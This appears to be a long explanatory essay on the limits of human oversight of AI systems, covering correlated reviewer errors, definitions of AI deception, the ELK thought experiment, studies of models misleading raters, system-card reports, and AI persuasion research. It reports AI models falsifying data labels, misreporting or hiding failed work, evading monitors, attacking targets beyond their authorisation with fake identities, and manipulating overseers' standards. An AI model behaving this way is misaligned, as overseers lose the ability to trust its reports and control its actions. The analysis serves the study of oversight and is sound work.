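### Adding a second reviewer

One remedy is to require a second approval, as the two-person rule does for some dangerous actions. If two reviewers each miss 5 percent of unsafe proposals and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. But requiring both approvals also blocks more safe proposals: if each reviewer wrongly refuses 5 percent of them, again independently, nearly 10 percent will be refused.

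Engineers who design redundant safety equipment have learned to distrust this kind of multiplication. A plant may have two pressure sensors in case one breaks, but a common-cause failure can affect both, as when solids plug the connection they share or someone miscalibrates them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several items to that cause. For two officers at the warning centre, a misleading summary would be the root cause, and their shared reliance on it would be the coupling factor.

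The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is perhaps the most common way to allow for this. It divides each item's failures into those that happen independently and those that come from a shared cause, and beta (β) is the shared fraction. The model assumes that a shared cause makes every item fail at once. If we apply it to two reviewers who each miss a proportion p of unsafe proposals, then approximately

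chance that both miss = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

With p at 5 percent and β at 20 percent, each reviewer independently misses 4 percent of unsafe proposals, and both miss the same one 0.16 percent of the time. The shared cause adds another 1 percent. Together, the two reviewers miss about 1.2 percent, nearly five times the rate given by simple multiplication. A third reviewer would reduce this to 1.0 percent, and further reviewers would hardly change it because they cannot reduce the 1 percent from the shared cause.

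It is hard to say whether a β of 20 percent is realistic for people. For industrial equipment, Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5 and 5 percent for the units that process signals and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and final elements, though they describe its scores as somewhat arbitrary. An older checklist by Humphreys goes up to 30 percent for equipment with the worst score on everything from separation to training. Two officers who work from one screen may well have more in common than two sensors do. If β were 10 percent, the two reviewers would miss 0.7 percent of unsafe proposals, and at 30 percent they would miss 1.6 percent.

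More seriously, the model treats β as fixed. How often a sensor connection gets plugged depends on conditions in the plant, but an AI system that can predict both reviewers might submit more of the proposals that exploit a weakness they share. The reviewers would then fail together much more often than their ordinary mistakes suggest.

### More reviewers, same summary

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 seems to favor larger committees. It concerns a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of them correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then larger groups (of odd size) are more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If reviewers each missed 5 percent of unsafe proposals, independently of one another, a panel of three deciding by majority would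 miss 0.7 percent and a panel of five about 0.1 percent.

The independence assumption fails when everyone relies on the same body of evidence, as Dietrich and List (2002) show in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. In their example, the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Jurors may interpret such evidence differently, but each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, who doesn't know about the wind either. The probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding more jurors cannot raise it above that.

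At the warning centre, the reviewers all rely on the system's summary. Suppose the summary makes one unsafe proposal in ten look safe and describes the others accurately, and each reviewer interprets the summary correctly 95 percent of the time. A single reviewer then refuses 86 percent of unsafe proposals, and a majority of three refuses 89 percent. A majority vote can't refuse more than 90 percent, however many reviewers take part.

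When a proposal's summary is misleading, adding reviewers makes them more likely to approve a proposal they should refuse, because a committee is better than any of its members at working out what the summary implies. A single reviewer has a 5 percent chance of misreading the summary and refusing the proposal by luck. For a majority of three, that chance falls to 0.7 percent.

In the published version of their paper, Dietrich and List (2004) add that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, depending on how strict the standard is. The warning centre has the same problem. If 10 percent of proposals are unsafe, and the summary makes a tenth of those and all of the safe ones look safe, then 1.1 percent of the proposals that look safe are unsafe. A centre that wanted to be 99 percent certain that a proposal was safe could not reach that level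 by asking more people to read the summary. Discussion among the readers would help only if somebody brought in evidence from elsewhere, so one officer who has phoned a field station may be worth more than several who have only read the screen.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong, and that shared errors can make unanimous mistakes more common than independence would predict. They also show that large panels of independent advisers should often disagree, even when the majority is almost certainly right. Among 20 such advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61 percent of cases. If a large group of reviewers hardly ever disagrees, either the cases are easy or the reviewers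 are probably not independent.

### Replacing the illustrative numbers

An organisation that wanted to know what its own approvals are worth would need its own figures.

| Quantity | Illustrative value | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are unsafe | 10% | The true safety of a random sample of proposals, including refused ones, by an investigation that does not rely on the system |
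| Chance that the overseer approves a safe or an unsafe proposal | 95% if safe; 5%, 50% or 95% if unsafe | Verdicts on proposals whose safety the testers already know, mixed into normal work |
| Number of versions the system can try | 14 or 60, all independent | How many versions it produces before submitting one, and how often verdicts differ between versions of the same plan |
| Accuracy of the overseer model | 100% or 90% | How well the system's predictions match verdicts that overseers give later |
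| Shared fraction of misses, β | 20% | How often separate reviewers miss the same unsafe test proposal |
| Unsafe proposals with a misleading summary | 10% | Differences between the summaries and the original reports, as judged by people who read the reports first |

Some of these measurements need a lot of data. An overseer who misses 5 percent of unsafe proposals has about a 5 percent chance of catching 60 in a row, so even a perfect score on 60 tests is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 5 percent. Joint misses are rarer, so measuring them takes more tests. Among 1,000 unsafe test proposals, two reviewers who each miss 5 percent would both miss two or three if they were independent and about twelve if β were 20 percent.

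A simpler measure uses a formula from survey statistics. If the average correlation between reviewers' errors is r, then k reviewers are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, so five reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used this formula to show that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent ones.

The hardest part is choosing the test proposals. If testers pick bad proposals at random, they learn how overseers perform against a system that doesn't select what it submits. To learn how overseers perform against a system that does, testers would need people or another AI system to search for unsafe proposals that win approval. The searchers would need to know at least as much about the overseers as the deployed system does, and testers would have to repeat the search as that system learned more about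 them.

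## Deception: shaping what the overseer sees

An AI system that searches for proposals its overseers will approve can find good ones, but it can also find bad ones whose faults the overseers can't see. If the system itself hides the faults, most people would call that deception. People also use the word for plain mistakes, invented facts and flattery, and a remedy for one of these may not help with another.

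### A definition in terms of causes

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition based on causal games, which are diagrams of what each party can observe, what it decides and how the decisions affect the outcome. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it as three conditions. A system deceives a person about a proposition if:

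- the system intentionally causes the person's decision;
- the person believes the proposition, and it is false;
- the system does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention are defined here by behaviour, so applying them doesn't require finding thoughts inside a machine. A person believes a proposition if they act as they would after observing it to be true, and would have acted differently after observing it to be false. A system intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so it would be willing to switch policies if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.

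Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this and then decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets two points for escaping attack and one for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak army means retreating. If the opponent attacks every army that retreats, a weak army scores one point by retreating and two by defending, so it defends. The opponent then acts as if the army were strong, which is false, and the army does not believe it. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak army would retreat and score three. The weak army therefore defends in order to avoid an attack, and all three conditions hold.

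The opponent can know that one defending army in ten is bluffing and still do best by holding back. Likewise, a duty officer may know that some all-clear recommendations are wrong and approve them because most are right, but the system can still deceive the officer by knowingly submitting a wrong one.

The table applies the definition to a recommendation to end an alert while the danger continues.

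| Behaviour | Example at the warning centre | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The system misreads a sensor and treats the danger as over in everything else it does | No, because it acts on the same false belief as the officer |
| Fabrication without a purpose | The system fills a gap in a report with an invented time, and would do so whatever the officer decided | No, because the invention is not there to change the decision |
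| Flattery | The system praises the officer's judgment before making its recommendation | Only if the praise wins approval while the officer holds a false belief that the system does not share |
| Selective omission | The system leaves out the one report that would make the officer refuse | Yes, if that is why it leaves the report out |
| Interference with a sensor | The system makes a camera show an old, quiet scene | Yes, if it does this to win approval; but a camera that visibly goes blank may cause no false belief |

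An officer can discover an omission by reading the original reports. Reading them won't reveal interference with a sensor, because the original reports will then be false too.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the system writes in its summary that four of five field stations see no activity. This is true, but only the fifth station has a view of the launch site, and it has reported activity. The summary can still be deceptive, because the definition doesn't require a false statement (the army in the war game never says anything). The officer is equally wrong about the danger whatever the reason for the omission, but whether it is deception depends on why the system left out the fifth station. One could test this by fixing the officer's decision in advance, so that the summary can't affect it. If the system then mentions the fifth station, it had been leaving it out to get approval. If it writes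 the same sentence, it is just bad at summarising.

The other hard case is the summariser whose supplier kept every update that raised the approval rate, until the qualifications disappeared from its summaries. The finished system would probably write the same confident summary even if the officer's decision were fixed, which suggests that it has no intention to mislead. But the qualifications would probably have survived if approvals during the year of updates had not depended on the wording. The causal definition applies to agents, meaning systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. The summariser may not be an agent in this sense on its own, but it is one when considered together with its training process.

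Under the looser definition used earlier, which is close to one by Peter Park and colleagues, this counts as deception regardless of where the intention lies.

### The vault and the camera

Both definitions assume that somebody can find out what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a thought experiment in which the people training a system cannot. An AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for a person to use. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes what a camera shows now and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose video should get the best rating. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it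 with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good.

In some sense the predictor must represent the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show afterward. Developers could add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, perhaps because a weak AI is running the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly when people can't tell.

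Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. As long as people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers. They differ only where a person would be fooled, and nobody can label those cases reliably. If people make mistakes in the labels, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies them.

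A human simulator is a system that uses a model of the overseer to generate its reports. If the warning centre trained its summariser only on whether officers agreed with the summaries, the summariser could become a human simulator.

The argument shows that a perfect training score is not evidence of honesty where people can't check, but not that real systems become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so even a merely possible failure counts against a method. In their example, the predictor and the person both reason with Bayesian networks (diagrams of how facts make other facts more or less likely), though the researchers expect real systems to be messier. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would keep answering honestly, since translating the predictor's knowledge may be the most natural way to answer, but they have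 no guarantee of this.

More cameras would help, particularly if they covered one another. Christiano and colleagues object that a sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the cameras, and they dislike having to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. The first objection matters less for less capable systems, which may not be able to defeat several sensors at once.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an idea that uses two worlds with identical camera images, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what actually happened. But answers can differ between the two worlds without being honest. In 2021 the Center hoped for significant progress within a year. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) still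 described the problem as unsolved.

### Ratings from an incomplete view

Lang and colleagues study a more ordinary version of the vault, in which the people who rate an AI system see only part of what it does. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can run a command in a way that keeps error messages out of the log. If raters take a clean log as a good sign, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

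To put this formally, let s be everything that happens in one attempt and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation o(s), such as the log, and has a belief B(s′ | o) about how likely each possible course of events s′ is, given that observation. The attempt therefore looks as if it is worth

G_obs(s) = the sum, over all s′, of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

In the model, a rater comparing two attempts is more likely to prefer the one with the higher G_obs, and the probability grows with the difference. Ordinary training from human feedback assumes that the rater saw everything. Given enough comparisons, it selects the policy (the system's whole way of acting) with the highest average G_obs, called J_obs, instead of the one with the highest average true value, J.

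The rater overestimates some attempts and underestimates others. If E⁺ is a policy's average overestimation and E⁻ its average underestimation, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if people overestimate it more (higher E⁺) and it looks better to them (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if people underestimate it less (lower E⁻) but it is actually worse (lower J). Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

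The main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same observation. Suppose training finds the policy that looks best, and it looks better than the truly best policy but performs worse. Then, by the theorem, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. This follows from the equation because the trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. That requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification.

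### When the worse method wins

An example with invented numbers shows both faults. Method A succeeds 70 percent of the time and displays an error message whenever it fails. Method B succeeds 60 percent of the time and never displays one. Method C is method A with an extra step that confirms each success on the screen, but the step takes time, so C succeeds only 65 percent of the time. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0.

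| How the rater treats an attempt with no message | A looks like | B looks like | C looks like | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a success | 70% | 100% | 65% | B |
| As 60% likely to be a success, whichever method produced it | 42% | 60% | 65% | C |
| According to the true success rate of the method that produced it | 70% | 60% | 65% | A |

A rater who assumes that silence means success prefers B to A. B's average overestimation is 40 points and A's is zero, so B is a case of deceptive inflation.

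General suspicion doesn't put A ahead of B. The rater in the middle row might be right that 60 percent of silent attempts succeed, because nearly all of them come from B. But A is silent when it succeeds, so the rater discounts A's successes along with B's failures, and A scores 70 percent of 60, or 42. B stays ahead of A as long as the rater gives silence any credit, because B is always silent and A is silent only 70 percent of the time. Suspicion also lets C beat both by proving its successes, which is overjustification because A is better.

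A rater who knows which method is in use and how often it succeeds prefers A. Lang and colleagues make the general point that an ideal reasoner who knew the system's exact policy would rate it correctly on average, even without observing anything, though they call this case unrealistic. To find out that B succeeds only 60 percent of the time, someone has to check a sample of its results using a method that B doesn't control.

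Developers could also try to correct for the rater's limited view, if they knew what the rater believed on seeing each log. Even then, some ambiguity may remain, because a successful installation can produce the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. Developers can then learn only an average value for the two cases from the ratings. In four tests with a simulated rater, this correction produced the best behaviour three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

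In their model, the rater's observations depend on what has happened in the world, and the AI doesn't write the account of it. The model therefore leaves out a danger that matters at the warning centre, where a decision-support system does write that account.

### What happened with real raters

The theory predicts that training on human approval can make bad work look better without making it better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could compare what was correct with what people approved.

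The researchers trained two small open models on rewards that stood in for human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One had learned from human judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the researchers studied how their evaluators checked programs. Because the evaluators relied on a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests.

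Thirty-five freelancers with experience of reading and question-answering judged the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. For each task, they evaluated outputs for 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The freelancers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

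| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people approved | Judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

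Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Training raised the chance that a bad program would pass from about 30 to 48 percent. The evaluators were no less careful with programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

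The reading model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its false evidence more convincing. The programming model learned to write tangled, hard-to-read programs, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

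Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers and, when they were wrong, misled people far less. This is good evidence that the misleading behavior came from rewarding apparent success rather than from training in general.

It is harder to say how far the result extends to overseers today. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the evaluators had little time and could only judge an output right or wrong. The programming reward was also easy to exploit. The researchers defend it because it matched their evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators matched each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively. Still, running the full set of tests would have closed that gap. The experiment shows that selection for approval can produce misleading output without a plan to mislead, in tasks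 where people had a fair chance of finding the truth. Nothing in it suggests that either model had such a plan.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the worry to AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf and may conceal failures in their reports. Mitchell and colleagues warn that weak oversight can reinforce itself if developers train agents on their users' feedback. Their position paper argues for this risk but, unlike the work of Wen and colleagues, provides no new measurements.

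### Deception in developers' own tests

An AI system may deceive because researchers told it to, trained it to, or put it in a situation where deception would be useful. It may also deceive in the course of ordinary work, and only this kind of deception is fully spontaneous. Wen and colleagues found that the difference affects detection. A method that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs did little better than guessing on their own model.

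Developers' tests often fall in between, because testers don't tell the model to deceive but choose situations that encourage it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, describes two such tests. One counts misleading statements in a model's final report on a coding task, such as false claims that it completed an action or checked its work. The other counts how often a model fails to mention that its search tool is broken when given a question that normally requires a search. With both models at their highest reasoning settings, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work about four times as often as Astra and failed to mention the broken tool about ten times as often.

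OpenAI selected the coding tasks to bring out dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it, so the rates are a poor guide to how often users encounter such reports. The tests also count false or incomplete accounts without establishing their cause. Some false claims may be fabrications without a purpose, but they are just as misleading to a user deciding whether to accept the work.

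Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems for strategic deception, looked for more purposeful behaviour by giving Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When people asked about this afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. In 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, it falsified nothing. The false labels were therefore probably not random slips, although the explanation may simply have made Astra more careful.

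The UK AI Security Institute ran simulations of difficult hacking exercises. In some of them, Astra tried to get malicious code into open-source software that was not part of the exercise. It created fake identities to deceive the developers whose approval the code needed, though nobody had asked it to get around their approval. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

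Astra often considered that these exercises might be simulated. In Apollo's tests, it mentioned being evaluated in about 41 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 percent at a higher one. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. A model might also attack a target only because it believes the target is fake.

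The system card comes closest to measuring spontaneous behaviour in a replay of 54,218 real coding tasks from inside OpenAI. Each model continued the work from the same point, with another AI simulating its tools' responses, and a monitoring model flagged misbehaviour. It raised minor flags, for behaviour such as overstated confidence and false claims of success, on 13.6 percent of tasks for Astra and 19.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It raised serious flags, for actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI lists deception and concealed uncertainty among the categories that declined.

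This is encouraging, but the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to. As with methods A and B, the count of visible failures could fall because there are fewer failures or because they are harder to see. OpenAI believes that serious acts, such as deleting data, would usually be detectable from the model's actions alone, but an overstated claim of success is harder to recognise without knowing what the model knew.

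Later that month, the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in internal tests, and OpenAI shelved its planned October release. According to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short in staying within its authorisation and in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". It did worse in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the tests or their results, outsiders can't judge how large the decline was or whether the false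 reports served a purpose.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks. Training that rewards completed work could also reward convincing but false claims of completion if nobody checks carefully enough. That would fit the pattern that Wen and colleagues found, but OpenAI has not established the cause and plans to investigate. Testers can find that a model misreports its actions only if they have a separate record of what it did. A user who has only the model's own report lacks such a record, like the person watching the vault through its camera.

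## Persuasion: shaping what the overseer believes

Even an overseer with a complete and accurate record has to decide what the record means and whether a proposal is good enough to approve. An AI system can influence those decisions by arguing for its proposal. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them, whether by explaining something clearly or by deceiving them.

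### Reasons, manipulation and threats

Rational persuasion gives people good reasons. For example, the system at the warning centre might point out that a sensor failed its last three tests, which is a good reason for the officer to trust that sensor less. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, for example by saving risky recommendations for the end of a night shift, when tired officers ask fewer questions. Coercion uses threats to make people comply. An officer may see that a recommendation is bad but approve it because the system threatens to stop passing on other warnings. People usually know when they are being threatened and can report it, but they often don't notice manipulation.

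Persuasion can defeat oversight even when every statement is true. An officer has time to consider only some of the relevant facts, and even a bad proposal usually has some facts in its favour. A good barrister can argue for either side but faces an opposing barrister in court, whereas nobody at the warning centre argues against the system's proposal. If the system can make a convincing case for any proposal, safe or unsafe, the officer's approval is hardly evidence of safety.

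It is also hard to say where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Suppose the system recommends ending an alert because four of the last five alerts of this kind were false and nothing about this one is unusual. Both premises are true, and they support the conclusion that this alert is probably false. The officer should still refuse, because a one-in-five chance of a missile attack is far too high. If the system was simply reporting relevant evidence, this is rational persuasion. But the system could have sent the same message because officers tend to confuse "probably false" with "safe to end", in which case it was exploiting a mistake in their reasoning.

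The order of options raises a similar problem. The system might offer three responses: keep the alert, lower it by one level or end it. If officers tend to pick whatever comes first, the system can get an alert ended by listing that option first. An option's position is no reason to choose it, so this is manipulation if the system picked the order for its effect. The options have to appear in some order, and even a random one would sway some officers, but it would sway them towards good and bad responses alike. A system that controls the order can use it to get bad proposals approved.

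Well-earned trust is harder still to classify. After 200 correct recommendations, the officer is right to trust the system more than on the first night. If the officer began with no idea how reliable the system was, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 202 chance, or about 0.5 percent, that the next recommendation is wrong. The rule assumes that the next recommendation comes from the same process as the others, which is false if the system is preparing a treacherous turn. Although each of the 200 recommendations was honest and the officer reasoned correctly about them, the sequence was manipulative if the system built up the trust in order to exploit it.

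Whether the system manipulated the officer therefore depends on why it chose its message, which the officer usually can't see. Resolving to listen only to good reasons gives the officer little protection.

### When the system changes the standard

A system can also change what an overseer counts as good enough. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this possibility mathematically. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system acts step by step, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. They let the reward function change as well. It depends on θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate events. The model contains a transition function

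T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which gives the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to a new world state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. The system influences a person if θ develops differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing. By this definition good advice is influence too.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting him, even though Bob at the start would never want this.

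Making the system plan over a shorter period would protect Bob but would not remove every incentive to influence people. Clickbait gets an immediate reward but damages the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead will take the damage into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is guaranteed to avoid all such incentives.

A two-step example with invented numbers shows how this affects approval. An alert is in force at the warning centre, and the officer is 95 percent sure that the danger has passed. At first, the officer believes that nobody should end an alert without being 99 percent sure. The system can first give a truthful briefing about the harm that long alerts do, after which the officer thinks 90 percent is enough. When the system then recommends ending the alert, the officer approves, but would have refused without the briefing.

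Under the strict standard, the briefing scores −1 because it wastes time, and ending the alert scores −10. Under the lenient standard, the briefing scores 0 and ending the alert scores +5. Doing nothing scores 0 under both. Whether the system should give the briefing and end the alert therefore depends on which standard applies. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible criteria.

| Criterion | Standard that counts | Result in the example | Main weakness |
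|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at each step | Go ahead (−1 + 5 = +4) | Often rewards changing the standard |
| Final reward | The standard at the end | Go ahead (0 + 5 = +5) | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The standard at the start | Don't (−1 − 10 = −11) | Can lock in a standard the person has good reason to change |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards the person would have had without the system | Don't (−11, if the officer would have stayed strict) | Gives up on helping people improve their standards |
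| Constrained real-time reward | The standard at each step, provided the system leaves its development unchanged | Don't, because the briefing changes it | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current standard, looking only one step ahead | Don't (−1 for the briefing) | Still allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One standard that somebody has declared correct | Depends on which one | Somebody has to choose it |
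| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to hold must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Don't, because the strict standard rates it lower | May rule out everything except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary training from human feedback to the final-reward criterion, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have changed how they judge. They warn that, without special measures, this training may teach a model to win raters over by any means available, including flattery and sounding authoritative. An approval gate has the same weakness if the officer decides only after hearing the system's case.

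The officer's first standard may not always be the right one to use. Suppose the officer was new to the job and didn't know that people die in accidents during long alerts. The briefing would then be useful education, though every number in the example would stay the same. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence on Bob can also seem desirable under a different story with the same mathematics. They infer that the mathematical structure alone may not determine which standard is right. Serving someone's first standard can also make that person miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates it.

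There is a good reason for an approval gate to use a standard that people settled before the proposal arrived, such as the centre's standing orders. The gate is meant to check the system, and it can't do that with a standard the system has just adjusted to suit its own proposal. If the briefing is right about long alerts, the centre can change its orders the following week, after people with more time and other sources have examined the claim. The drawback is that tonight's alert may last too long. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the earlier standard is a privileged reward, so someone still has to choose it, and the system may be able to influence that person over a longer period.

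### How well AI systems persuade people

These incentives matter only if AI systems can change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on a political issue. They rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. One version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month.

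The researchers also tested the kind of search Christiano described. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant received the one predicted to change their opinion most. This added 2.3 points on average for two openly available models. The smaller one went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points.

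Giving a model information about the person's views or background increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. The most effective of eight strategies was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled humans in four experiments, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the results for political opinions.

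| Human persuaders | Preparation or experience | Effect of humans, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations each | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had helped choose | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
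| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two more 4-hour sessions, with practice against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

All the groups except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap. Speed and volume probably explain much of it. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation.

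Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. An overseer could similarly mistake a long, detailed case for a well-checked one.

In the last experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

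Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again. Among those who answered the questions on political opinions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

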